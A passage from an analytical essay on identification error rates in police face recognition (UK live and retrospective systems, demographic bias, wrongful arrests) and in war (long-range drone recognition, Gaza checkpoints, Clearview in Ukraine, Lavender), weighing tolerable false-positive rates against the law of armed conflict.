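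That is a real improvement, and much better than the laboratory's street test would predict at the default threshold. At that test's rate of 1 in 6,000, 3 million faces would have set off 500 false alerts. A stricter threshold probably explains much of the difference. At a threshold of 0.64, NeoFace made no false matches in about 4,000 walks, even with 178,000 photographs on the list. Four thousand walks are too few to confirm a rate as low as the Met's, but the result is consistent with it. According to *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), official cameras at Holyhead port used the same 0.64 setting with lists of 1,942 and 4,867 photographs and raised no alerts.

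The low rates therefore apply when the threshold is strict, the list has roughly 10,000 photographs or fewer, those photographs are clear, and the cameras capture faces from the front. A police force can change any of these conditions. In its national guidance, the College of Policing says only that the false-positive rate should be below 1 in 1,000 in most situations. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the 3 million faces the Met scanned would have set off 3,000 false alerts, and about 59% of all its alerts would have been wrong.

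Good results in London don't guarantee good results elsewhere. Essex Police paused its live face-recognition deployments after finding possible problems with accuracy and bias, the UK's data-protection regulator (the ICO) reported in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

### Skin colour, sex and age

In the 2022 street test, most of the volunteers falsely matched at low thresholds were black. At 0.56, NeoFace matched 33 volunteers to a stranger, of whom 22 were black and three were white, although black volunteers made 29% of the walks and white volunteers 45%. At 0.6 and above, there were too few false matches to establish a difference. Tony Mansfield, who wrote the study, later told members of Parliament that he believed the police did not use the low thresholds, according to Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition*.

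Corsight's system showed a similar pattern. With a list of 18,000 and a threshold of 50, the laboratory expected a false-positive rate of about 1 in 375 for black women. That rate does not meet the College of Policing's guideline, although the average for everyone, 1 in 1,900, does. At a threshold of 55, only three volunteers had false alerts, none of them white. The laboratory considers the system equitable at that setting because the difference is not statistically significant, but three people are too few to prove or rule out a bias.

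Differences in detection were less consistent. NeoFace did worst on black women and Corsight on white men, and neither gap was statistically significant.

Eight of the Met's 10 false alerts in 2024–25 involved black people. The BBC quotes the force as saying that "any demographic imbalances observed are not statistically significant". Whether that is right depends on how many of the people who walked past the cameras were black. If the proportion was the same as in London's population in the 2021 census, about 13.5%, the chance of eight or more out of ten would be below 1 in 100,000. If it was half, the chance would still be only about 5%. Both calculations assume that the alerts were independent, which they may not have been if one person set off several. The watchlist may also be partly responsible, because software usually confuses people with others of the same sex and ethnicity. If a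 list contains many young black men, young black men who walk past will set off more of the false alerts, whichever algorithm is used.

The largest measured differences come from software that searches still pictures. British police use it roughly 25,000 times a month to compare images of unknown suspects with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, published test results for this software in December 2025. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) gives its false-positive rates at a threshold of 0.8. The false-positive rate is the share of searches for somebody absent from the test database that returned at least one false match.

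| Group | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |
| All men | 1.5% |
| All women | 3.8% |
| Aged 12–20 | 3.3% |
| Aged 21–29 | 5.2% |
| Aged 30–41 | 2.2% |
| Aged 42–76 | 0.1% |

The rate for black people is more than 100 times the rate for white people. The exact ratio is unreliable because the white figure is based on very few false matches, but chance cannot explain a gap of this size. The difference between women and men comes largely from black women. Among Asian volunteers, men had the higher rate, but the difference was not statistically significant. At the same threshold, false matches are likely to be much more common for everyone with a database of 19 million photographs than with the test database of about 180,000.

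The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) says more mildly that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly include some groups "in a limited set of circumstances". It also says that the software finds over 99% of people in the database at the setting police use. In the laboratory's figures, that rate corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower.

A threshold of 0.9 would have removed every false match in the test, but it would have cut the detection rate from 99% to 92%, and to 83% for black men. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces had already got one measure against the bias overturned, after complaining that it gave them fewer potential suspects. The complaint had some basis, since some of the lost suspects would have been the right ones. But a low threshold puts people at risk of being wrongly suspected because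 their old custody photographs resemble a stranger's face.

Better software can remove most of this conflict. The laboratory used the same pictures to test an algorithm that the Home Office has bought from Idemia. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025) reports a range of thresholds at which the algorithm found everybody and made no false matches, so no group did worse than another. When the testers lowered the threshold until 5% of searches gave a false match, only the differences by age were significant. However, the pictures were good, as the photographers usually took another if the first was blurred or the person's eyes were shut.

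### When officers accept a false match

In July 2025, officers in Tennessee arrested Angela Lipps at gunpoint while she was babysitting her neighbours' children. According to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026), an article from a company that sells face-comparison software, a face-recognition system had matched her to a bank thief. She spent about four months in jail before bank records and similar evidence cleared her.

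Having an officer compare the pictures is a weak safeguard against this kind of error. If the thief is not in the database, the top result is whichever innocent person looks most like the thief, possibly out of millions. The officer will see a strong likeness because the software selected for it. The officer's agreement adds little new evidence, just as the missing IFF reply added little in the Tornado case.

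CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to the technology in recent years. McConvey's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (2026) reports that police in Jacksonville, Florida, treated possible matches as sufficient grounds for arrest instead of as leads to investigate. Nobody has published the number of searches behind these arrests, so an error rate can't be calculated from them, and other wrongful arrests may never have become public.

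In its reply to the 2025 findings, the Home Office said that a trained user and an investigating officer look at every possible match, and that investigators always seek other evidence before acting. Police inspectors reported in November 2026 that this did not always happen. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), summarising an article in the *Guardian*, says some investigators did not know that a match was only a lead, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on a match. Some users also uploaded pictures that were blurred or showed several faces, and the near-perfect laboratory scores are a poor guide to accuracy on such pictures.

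Live cameras give officers a better chance to correct a mistake because the person is standing in front of them. Officers can ask for a name or an identity document, which is evidence the software did not have. The Met says that none of its 10 false alerts led to an arrest.

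## Identifying individuals in war by face and by data

A drone crew watching someone from several hundred metres away can't check a doubtful match by asking the person for identification, as a police officer in London can, and the face on the crew's screen may be only 20 pixels high. Much of the published evidence on recognising people in such conditions comes from BRIAR, a programme of IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (Aykac, Brogan and colleagues, 2024) lists counterterrorism and the protection of military forces among the possible uses of long-range identification.

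### Recognising people from far away and from above

BRIAR's researchers film volunteers outdoors from up to 1,000 metres away and at angles of up to 50 degrees, using cameras on the ground, on rooftops and on drones. *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* describes a collection of images and video of 1,760 people. The volunteers wear different clothes in the reference pictures and the outdoor video, so the software cannot identify them by their clothing.

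*Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (Liu, Chimitt and colleagues, 2025) describes FarSight, the best-documented system. FarSight compares a person's face, body shape and gait (way of walking), and gives more weight to whichever is clearest. *Restore What Matters* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives results for the face alone. The table shows how many listed people each system missed at a threshold where 1% of unlisted people set off a false match.

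| System | Faces in the video | Listed people missed |
|---|---|---|
| FarSight, using face, gait and body | Visible | 44.9% |
| FarSight, using face, gait and body | Hidden or too small | 69.3% |
| Face recognition alone (Guo and colleagues) | Visible | 49.9% |
| FarSight in NIST's test | Visible | 32% |
| Another BRIAR team in NIST's test | Visible | 54% |
| Two commercial systems in NIST's test | Visible | 53% and 66% |

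NIST's test was easier in one way, because its reference pictures included some that resembled mugshots.

Liu and colleagues also report a success rate of 95.5%, but in that test the person is always on the list, and a success means only that the right name is among the top 20. Such a result could help an analyst with time to compare 20 faces, but not a weapon.

A false-positive rate of 1% is about 3,000 times the rate London's police reported on the street. Suppose a drone films 1,000 people, five of whom are on its list. If it performed as FarSight did in the NIST test, it would find three or four of the five and wrongly match about ten others, so roughly three quarters of its matches would be wrong. The lists in that test averaged only 559 people. At the same threshold, a list of 10,000 would produce a false match for about one unlisted person in six, if everyone were equally easy to confuse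 with someone on the list.

The software does better when it only has to check whether someone is a particular person. In that task, FarSight confirmed 83% of true matches and accepted 0.1% of false ones. A crew about to attack a specific person could use this as a last check, and failing to confirm a true match would often only delay the attack. But the 0.1% comes from comparing volunteers, few of whom were presumably related, and the rate may be higher if the person in the target's car is a close relative, such as his brother.

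### Lenses, air and disguise

Face recognition depends less on distance than on how many pixels cover the face. Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026), in *GaitFace*, filmed 70 people from the third floor of a building 100 metres away. Through a zoom lens, their eyes were about 55 pixels apart, and four recognition programs missed between 0.4% and 2.5% of true matches. Without zoom, their eyes were about 4 pixels apart, and the programs did little better than guessing. But a zoom lens covers only a small area, so somebody has to know where to point it. The volunteers had also stopped and faced the camera.

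At longer distances, moving air blurs and bends the image. Hom, Grother and Ngan (2025) report in *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* that algorithms searching a list of 48,000 could recognise cooperative people through a long lens at 300 metres, even in strong turbulence. Accuracy dropped significantly at 650 metres and beyond.

Accuracy also depends on how similar the camera is to those used in training. An earlier paper on the same system, *FarSight* (2023), reports that face recognition put the right person in the top 20 for 66% of searches at 100 metres but 91% at 400 metres. The paper attributes this to the cameras at the longer distances being more like those used to collect the training data. The figure for drones was 73%. There is little evidence from drones alone, and the drone test that Aykac and colleagues describe had only 44 people.

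Cleaning up the video helps little. A restoration program fills in lost detail according to what faces usually look like, which can make a picture clearer but less like the person in it. When Guo and colleagues trained the restoration and recognition programs together to avoid this, the share of people missed fell only from 52.4% to 49.9%. But *TransFIRA+* (2026) finds that software can still recognise people in many BRIAR images that look badly degraded. A drone crew therefore cannot judge well from the look of a picture whether a match is reliable.

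Enemies would probably be harder to recognise than these volunteers, who weren't trying to hide. *Long-Range Video Presentation Attack Detection* (2026) points out that neither BRIAR nor FarSight tests resistance to spoofing, for example with a mask of another person's face. The people in the two newest collections described in *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* were overwhelmingly white, so results from those collections may not apply to people in Gaza or Afghanistan.

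Still, the technology is improving fast. On the same test, the first version of FarSight missed 79% of listed people and the 2025 version missed 45%. On NIST's video from a sports arena, the lowest miss rate fell from 24% in 2015 to 3% in 2024. The systems available now are probably better than those in the table, since even the figure Guo and colleagues published in September 2026 matches one the FarSight team reported in 2025.

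### Face recognition on drones

The US Air Force has paid RealNetworks, a Seattle company, for face recognition on small drones under a contract worth $729,056. TechSpot's *USAF begins implementing facial recognition on some of its drone fleet* reports that the company completed the work by the end of 2022. Vice's *US Military Signs Contract to Put Facial Recognition on Drones* reports that the software was for drones on special operations missions. The summary on HigherGov, a contracts database, also lists intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance among the uses, and says the work would "open the opportunity for real-time autonomous response by the robot".

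That response could range from following a person to attacking one. Gizmodo notes that drones of this size are not usually armed, and the contract is not evidence that any drone has attacked someone because of a face match. But a scouting drone can pass a name and position to an armed aircraft, along with any mistake in the match. TechSpot gives the software's accuracy as 98.85%, which means little without the distance, camera angle and false-positive rate.

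### Gaza's checkpoints

On 23 November 2023 the UN's humanitarian office reported that Israeli forces were ordering displaced Palestinians to show their identity documents and undergo what appeared to be a face scan. The Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, cites a New York Times report that the Israeli intelligence unit 8200 ran a mass face-recognition programme. The programme used Google Photos among other tools and could pick faces out of crowds and "grainy drone footage". According to The Intercept (2024), an Israeli official told the Times that Google's product worked better than the alternatives and helped to compile a "hit list" of people alleged to have taken part in the Hamas attack of 7 October.

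The best-known mistake involved the poet Mosab Abu Toha, whom soldiers pulled aside at a checkpoint as his family tried to flee to Egypt. He says they handcuffed and blindfolded him, then beat and interrogated him for two days, according to Engadget's *Israel’s military reportedly used Google Photos to identify civilians in Gaza*. Before letting him go, they told him it had been a "mistake". He says he has no connection to Hamas, and Israel never charged him. Whistleblowers cited by the Lieber Institute said the systems had flagged other civilians as wanted militants, leading to wrongful arrests.

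It isn't clear what the mistake was in Abu Toha's case. The software may have confused his face with a militant's, or it may have recognised him correctly from a list that should not have included him. A better algorithm would prevent only the first kind of error. Google said its product does not supply the identities of unknown people in photographs, which is compatible with the reports if the military supplied the names itself.

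Faces are much easier to recognise at a checkpoint than in a drone's video, because people stop close to the camera. But nobody has published how many people the Israeli system scanned or how many it wrongly flagged, so there is no error rate to compare with the police figures. Even a low error rate could harm many people. If 100,000 displaced people passed through and the system wrongly flagged one in 1,000, soldiers would have 100 innocent people to question, and the beating Abu Toha describes shows that such questioning can turn violent.

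### Ukraine and the dead

Ukraine's defence ministry began using face-recognition software from the American company Clearview AI in March 2022. The software searches pictures collected from the internet, including 2 billion from Russian social media, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI makes face biometrics service available to Ukraine Ministry of Defense*. Ukraine's vice prime minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said it was meant to identify dead Russian soldiers and inform their families (Reuters, in The Japan Times, 2022). By mid-April, Ukraine had scanned the faces of more than 8,600 dead soldiers and contacted 582 families, according to IAPP's *Ukraine's use of facial recognition to identify dead Russian soldiers could backfire* (2022).

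Those numbers do not give a success rate, because Ukraine may have identified soldiers without contacting their families. Officials were impressed, however. In Bergengruen (2023), *Ukraine’s ‘Secret Weapon’ Against Russia Is a Controversial U.S. Tech Company*, a deputy interior minister says the software often identified soldiers from grainy photographs, even when their eyes were closed or their faces partly burned. But a search through billions of pictures is likely to find someone similar, so an official who sees a convincing likeness may not learn that it was wrong. BioEdge reports that US military medical examiners had not adopted face recognition for the dead because professional forensic organizations did not accept it. A US Energy Department report cited by ZME Science found that the technology works much less well on decomposing bodies.

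If the software misidentifies a dead soldier, the wrong family may hear that their son has been killed. The same error at a checkpoint could get someone detained or killed. A Clearview adviser proposed using the software to vet people at checkpoints, and *Seeing Through the Fog of War* reports that Ukrainian police used it to identify prisoners and to confirm the identities of civilians travelling inside the country. There is better evidence for these uses than for any use in choosing whom to attack.

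### Lavender

Israel's Lavender system reportedly identified people by data about them instead of by their faces. *‘Lavender’*, by the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham (2024), describes the system based on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers (+972 Magazine, 2024). According to Fortune (2024), the system looked for certain characteristics and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 based on how many they had. People with high scores became potential targets, as many as 37,000 at one point.

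The officers said about 10% of the people Lavender marked were errors. In Abraham's account, the figure came from a manual check of several hundred of the people marked, chosen at random, about two weeks into the war. The army then gave officers sweeping approval to use the lists. If the check covered 300 people and found 30 errors, sampling alone would leave a range of about 7% to 14% for the true error rate.

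This error rate is the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, so on a list of 37,000 it would mean 3,700 people. If Lavender scored 2 million people, only about 0.2% of non-targets would have been wrongly marked. That false-positive rate would look excellent in a laboratory report, but nearly everyone in Gaza was a non-target, so it would still mean thousands of people wrongly marked.

The definition of an error is less certain. The excerpt in Longreads (2024) mentions people with only a loose connection to militant groups or none at all, while Common Dreams mentions people outside Hamas's military wing. Marking a clerk in Hamas's government as a target would be an error by the second definition but perhaps not by the first. The people checking the sample presumably relied on the army's own intelligence, so they could have missed mistakes in it, just as a test against the American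 target database would have missed the error involving the school in Minab.

Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to make sure that the target was a man. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. The check would catch women whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not male civilians, so it probably left the error rate close to 10%.

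The share of civilians among the dead could be much higher than 10%. Abraham reports that the army systematically attacked marked men at home, usually at night with their families present. The Conversation describes a separate system, Where's Daddy?, that alerted the military when the men returned home. Such attacks would kill people who were not on the list even if the list had no errors.

The Israeli military told the *Guardian* that it directs strikes only at military targets and military operatives. It said the system was a database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of operatives approved for attack. Nover notes in *Israel’s lethal AI* that the statement did not deny that Lavender exists, and Fortune says it could not verify the officers' accounts. The two sides may partly be describing different things, because a database built for cross-checking becomes a target list in practice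 if officers approve its entries in 20 seconds. They disagree largely about whether officers did so. The 10% figure comes from anonymous sources, so it is less reliable than a published test result.

### Identity and the right to attack

Even a correctly identified person may not be a lawful target. Under the law of armed conflict, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Forces may normally attack enemy fighters, but not those who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Military medics are also protected. An attack on a lawful target is still unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A face provides almost none of this information, and a score based on past data may be out of date.

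As with the school in Minab, better recognition cannot correct errors in a target list. If 10% of the people on a list should not be there, about 10% of attacks would be aimed at the wrong person even with perfect recognition. That figure does not count attacks on fighters who were correctly listed but had since surrendered.

Face recognition is easier to justify as a reason to hold fire than as a reason to shoot. A drone could check that the man in the car is the one its commanders chose, or recognise a doctor from a list of hospital staff. As with IFF, a match with a protected person would be useful evidence, but the lack of a match would be little evidence that the person is not protected.

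Using a face-recognition match as permission to fire is much more dangerous. A fighter who surrenders is likely to stand still in the open, facing the people he is surrendering to, and face recognition works best in those conditions. A weapon that fired at every match could therefore be more likely to recognise and attack a fighter who had surrendered than one still fighting.

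## What error rate could be tolerated

In the published tests, FarSight runs at a setting where 1% of unlisted people trigger a false match. Whether that rate would be tolerable in a weapon depends on how many real targets are nearby and what share of mistaken engagements people will accept.

Suppose an armed force decides that no more than a share *w* of a weapon's engagements may be wrong. If the weapon has detection rate *h* and base rate *b* and fires at everything it flags, rearranging the formula for the wrong-engagement share gives the highest false-positive rate it may have:

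*F* = *whb* / ((1 − *b*)(1 − *w*))

If one object in 100 is an enemy, the weapon finds 90% of the enemies, and no more than 5% of the objects it identifies as enemies can be something else, then *F*, the share of non-enemies it mistakes for enemies, can be at most about 0.05%, or 1 in 2,100. FarSight's rate of 1% is about 20 times too high.

The table gives the highest tolerable false-positive rate for different mixes of objects, with detection at 90%. The last column uses the rough share of mistaken attacks by American forces in 1991.

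| Enemies among all objects | At most 5% wrong | At most 1% wrong | At most 0.14% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 21 | 1 in 110 | 1 in 790 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 190 | 1 in 990 | 1 in 7,100 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 78,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 21,000 | 1 in 110,000 | 1 in 790,000 |

The top row might describe a warship on the open sea during a missile attack, with no civilian traffic nearby. The bottom row might describe a town where one person or vehicle in 1,000 is a lawful target. A weapon with a false-positive rate of 1% would be wrong in about 1% of its engagements at sea and about 92% of its engagements in the town.

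Software can reach very low error rates. The London police figure of 1 in 300,000 would meet every entry in the table but one, though the police chose favourable conditions that a weapon would rarely have in combat.

The rates in the table are also per object, no matter how many times the weapon checks it. A drone that circles for two hours may check the same truck 100 times. If the errors were independent, the error rate per check would have to be about 100 times lower than the rate in the table. But a truck that looks like a tank once will probably look like one again, so the required rate per check is somewhere between those two.

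### When caution costs lives

A strict threshold lets through some enemies, who can then kill people. The Office of Technology Assessment graphed this trade-off, with the strictness of measures against friendly fire on the horizontal axis and casualties on the vertical axis. As the measures get stricter, losses to friendly fire fall and losses to the enemy rise, so total losses are lowest somewhere in the middle. Suppose friendly fire kills 30 people and the enemy kills 20 under lax rules, 10 and 30 under moderate rules, and 2 and 60 under very strict rules. The moderate rules are best, with 40 deaths in total, even though friendly fire kills five times as many people under them as under the very strict rules.

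Those numbers are invented, because the office put none on its graph and said broad data on friendly-fire rates did not exist. Its one example of too much caution is doubtful. Some alleged that strict identification rules in 1991 had let an Iraqi fighter escape and later shoot down an American jet, but the Pentagon believed a missile from the ground had hit the jet.

The low point also depends on how much danger the shooters are in. Many of the Americans who fired on their own side in 1991 were in no immediate danger and could have taken more time, so the office thought that more conservative rules might reduce total casualties when American forces are clearly superior. An unmanned weapon can often be used even more cautiously, because nobody dies if the enemy shoots it down while it waits. This doesn't apply if the weapon is protecting a crewed ship. The office's graph counts only one's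 own casualties, and adding civilians would move the low point towards stricter rules.

For a single decision, the best threshold depends on what each mistake would cost. Trsek (2014), in *Cutting the Cord*, a paper he wrote as a US Air Force lieutenant colonel, defines the risk of using a weapon as the probability of misidentifying the target multiplied by the consequence. Suppose that sparing an enemy would cost *L* lives and hitting a harmless object would cost *K*. If *p* is the chance that the object is an enemy, firing saves lives on average when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*K*, which means when

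*p* > *K* / (*K* + *L*)

If an incoming object is either a missile that could kill 200 sailors or a friendly jet with a crew of two, firing at it saves lives on average if the chance of a missile is above 1%. If the alternative to a missile is an airliner with 290 people on board, the chance has to be above 59%. A single limit, such as 5% wrong engagements, would therefore be too strict in some situations and too lax in others.

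### What the law requires

The law of armed conflict does not let commanders simply add up lives in this way. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, forbids directing attacks at civilians. It also requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to treat a person as a civilian when in doubt. A similar presumption protects objects that normally have a civilian use, such as schools. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but its military's law of war manual also requires feasible precautions.

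None of these rules contains a number. "Feasible" means practicable or possible in the circumstances, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026) notes that there is no fixed list of checks. The rule on doubt cannot mean that any doubt forbids an attack, since a pilot firing at a distant aircraft always has some. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) that an attacker in doubt must assess whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack". Courts judge a commander by the information reasonably available at the time, a principle that comes from a trial of German generals after the Second World War.

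In 2013 the Obama administration went further, requiring "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt in strikes on terrorism suspects outside areas of active fighting, but it did not define the phrase as a percentage. If near certainty meant 99% for each target, a force that attacked 5,500 targets, as Central Command had in Iran by 11 March 2026, would still expect 55 mistakes.

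The law has good reason not to set a tolerable error rate. The duty to verify applies to each attack, so a commander who has reason to think a building is a school can't justify attacking it by citing the force's low average error rate. But a reasonable mistake may be lawful even if it kills many people. A weapon's error rate is evidence about whether using it was reasonable, and it is stronger evidence if the commander knew the rate.

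*AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) applies this to Minab. It cites a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said that the agency's own rules required it to recheck fully developed targets every three to five years, and that analysts had repeatedly warned their superiors that records had gone years without review. If he is right, the agency knew its list contained errors, though not necessarily this one. Woodcock and Dorsey also worry that fast, software-driven targeting will change what counts as reasonable, because checks that nobody has time for will come to seem infeasible.

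### Expected mistakes and the law

Nathan Wood argues in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) that a weapon can be lawful even if its user expects it to shoot some civilians by mistake. In his example, an enemy command centre in a city has five to ten civilians inside, and up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate to the military value of destroying it. A bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would recognise the soldiers by their uniforms, but would also shoot three to five civilians after mistaking mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols. Wood concludes that the law would require using the drone, since attackers must choose the means that harms fewer civilians.

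The example also shows a weakness of the wrong-engagement share. If the drone shoots 40 soldiers in the building and four civilians, 9% of its engagements are wrong. The bombing counts as one engagement, aimed at a lawful target, so its share is zero even though it kills more civilians. A limit on wrong engagements has to come with a limit on civilian harm, or it will favour large bombs.

The ICRC would not accept Wood's reasoning. It considers each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a person or object to be a separate attack, which must comply with the law. On that view, the drone would be attacking a civilian each time it shot a cleaner. Wood replies that only people can carry out attacks, and that the person who launched the drone directed it at the command centre. For the same reason, they disagree about vehicles. The ICRC thinks it would be unlawful to release a weapon against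 troop carriers where one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. Wood thinks it could be lawful to use an anti-tank weapon near construction vehicles that it might mistake for tanks, if the objective is important enough and no more precise weapon is available.

The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about what counts as one attack. Its reading seems better suited to a weapon that searches a wide area, because otherwise a commander could call a whole district the target and treat every misidentified person in it as incidental harm. Wood's reading is more persuasive for a single, clearly military building. But his example assumes that the attacker knows in advance the drone will shoot three to five civilians and not 30, and that there is no third option, such as waiting until the cleaners have gone home.

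### As good as people

Trsek thinks a machine is good enough if it identifies targets as well as people do. He borrows from the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by its answers alone, and proposes comparing machines and people only by their results. If the machine does at least as well, he sees no added risk and no reason to reject it because of how it identifies targets. He limits this argument to planned attacks on surface targets and combat between aircraft, where pilots already rely on electronic information to fire at things they cannot see.

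Trsek adds that a commander could program how confident a weapon must be before it fires, which is impossible to do uniformly with people. He accepts that a high threshold will sometimes make the mission fail. The threshold is useful only if the weapon's confidence is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the weapon is right.

Heller (2023), a legal scholar, argues that machines will inevitably come to follow the law of war better than soldiers do, because bias, emotion and physical limits distort human decisions in combat so much. He says critics compare autonomous weapons with an ideal soldier who perceives accurately and is unaffected by negative emotions, and that no such soldier exists.

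The record partly supports this. The man on the Vincennes who reported a descending aircraft had the correct height in front of him, and fear would not have made a computer misread it. But many of the other mistakes came from wrong or missing information, which would have misled a machine too. Saying that it is "a matter of time" also does not justify using any particular weapon before that time comes.

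A bigger difficulty is that nobody knows the human error rate. The rough figures range from 0.14% for American attacks in 1991 to 3.6% for artillery missions in exercises and 18% for Patriot crews, who worked with largely automatic equipment. A weapon with 1% wrong engagements would have about seven times the error rate of the American attacks and just over a quarter of the artillery crews' rate. Friendly fire's share of casualties, whether 2% or 15 to 20%, does not measure how often engagements go wrong.

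Even a precise human figure from one war would be hard to apply to another place, as the last column of the table shows. If half the objects the soldiers of 1991 looked at were enemies, a share of 0.14% means that they wrongly fired at about 1 harmless object in 790. If only one in 100 was an enemy, they wrongly fired at about 1 in 78,000. These would be very different levels of skill, and nobody recorded what proportion of the objects were enemies. Without that information, nobody can say how the same soldiers would have done in a town, or whether a given machine would do better there.

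It is also unclear which people the machine should match. The crew of the USS Sides judged that Iran Air Flight 655 was no threat, while the crew of the USS Vincennes shot it down. A machine that did as well as the average of the two crews would still be worse than a good crew that was not under attack.

Some writers reject the comparison between people and machines altogether. Woodcock and Dorsey point out that people and software produce the outcome together. Bo (2025), a researcher in international law, also argues against framing the question as machine error versus human error. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons*, an earlier article by Wood, proposes comparing people who use an autonomous weapon with people who use ordinary ones. According to Wood, no weapon has a single reliability figure, because a rifle jams more often in a sandy desert and less often if its owner keeps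 it clean. Wood's comparison is fairer than one between a machine in a laboratory and a frightened gunner, but it needs even more data, since the figure for each weapon depends on its users, task and location.

Matching the human error rate might not be enough if autonomous weapons make attacks cheaper and more frequent. At an error rate of 0.14%, 20,000 attacks would include 28 mistakes, and 200,000 would include 280.

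### One fault in every weapon

An average error rate also doesn't show how mistakes are distributed. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, argues that a fleet of autonomous weapons could fail catastrophically even if each weapon were less likely to err than a person. A flaw in one weapon's software is probably in every other weapon of that type. People in the same situation often come to different conclusions, so thousands of them are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way.

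Suppose 1,000 human crews each have a 1% chance of attacking a wrong target on a given day. They make ten mistakes a day on average, and between 4 and 16 on most days. Now suppose 1,000 identical weapons replace them, and the weapons make no mistakes except on one day in 200, when a shared fault causes every weapon to attack a wrong target. They would average five mistakes a day, half the human figure, but they would work perfectly for months and then make 1,000 mistakes in one day.

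Scharre gives a real example of a shared fault, though it did not involve shooting. When eight F-22 fighters first flew to the Pacific, their computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line. The designers knew the line existed, but tests had not revealed how crossing it would affect the software.

A fault can do more harm the longer it lasts before someone can stop it. Scharre compares weapons that could all use the same sensor and software to find enemy radars. An American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. An Israeli Harpy searches for more than two and a half hours but can destroy only one target, because it destroys itself too. A reusable autonomous drone could fly for 8 to 24 hours and keep firing until it ran out of missiles. If the software began to mistake friendly radars for enemy ones, the drone could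 do far more damage than the HARM, even at the same error rate. If 200 drones with this fault each attacked twice an hour, they would make 200 wrong attacks before someone stopped them half an hour later.

If a person approves each target, the first mistake might still happen, but the operator could refuse the next one. Scharre notes that this works only if the operator has enough information to make a real decision. A review of twenty seconds per target, as reported for Lavender, would be a poor safeguard.

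People are less independent than his argument suggests. The Patriot crews of 2003 had the same training and the same false tracks, and the wrong label on the school in Minab would have misled any crew that received it. After the first accident, programmers can also correct the software in every weapon at once, whereas Hawley was still reporting similar Patriot mistakes in tests ten years later. These points reduce the difference between people and machines but don't remove it. Even Trsek, who is much more favourable to autonomous weapons, concedes that errors in programming the rules of engagement could have widespread effects. An enemy who discovers such a fault may also be able to trigger it before anyone corrects it.

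Scharre doesn't say how much better than people a machine would need to be. The tolerable error rate also depends on how much harm one fault can do. If the shared fault in the example appeared on one day in 2,000 instead of one in 200, it would still cause 1,000 wrong attacks that day. To reduce that number, a force has to limit how many weapons of one type operate at once, how long they fly and how much ammunition they carry, or use different software in different units. A force that did this could reasonably tolerate a higher error rate per weapon than one that released its entire fleet for a day.

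### Weapons aimed at people

The ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that select people as targets, regardless of their error rate, and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. One of its officials stressed in August that it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons (Al-Monitor, 2026). It would allow the others only against objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships, and only where no civilians are present.

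The ICRC's reason is that a tank remains a military target from the moment someone activates the weapon until it strikes, whereas a person's status can change in seconds and can depend on intentions. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them for the enemy may lose protection while doing so. The two could look identical to a sensor. States even disagree on what a white flag means. France and Belgium regard it as surrender, while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. The ICRC concludes that nobody can turn these judgments into numerical values for a weapon's target profile, the description it compares with its sensor data.

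Wood thinks this is too much to require. The law protects a soldier who *clearly* expresses an intention to surrender, so the attacker does not have to guess at unexpressed intentions. Software can recognise someone who has put down a weapon and raised both hands. A pilot in a fast jet usually cannot tell whether the soldiers below are wounded, but the law does not forbid air attacks for that reason.

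This is a good answer to the claim that machines can never recognise surrender, but recognising it most of the time may not be enough. Suppose a weapon faces 100 enemy soldiers, recognises 95% of those who are surrendering, and fires at everyone else. If ten are surrendering, it fires at 90 fighters and, on average, 0.5 people who have surrendered, so about 0.6% of its engagements are wrong. If the unit collapses and 80 surrender, it fires at 20 fighters and, on average, four people who have surrendered, so 17% are wrong. The weapon would therefore fire on more people who had surrendered when the battle was nearly won. A large swarm of such weapons could leave no survivors, which the ICRC says may violate the ban on denying quarter.

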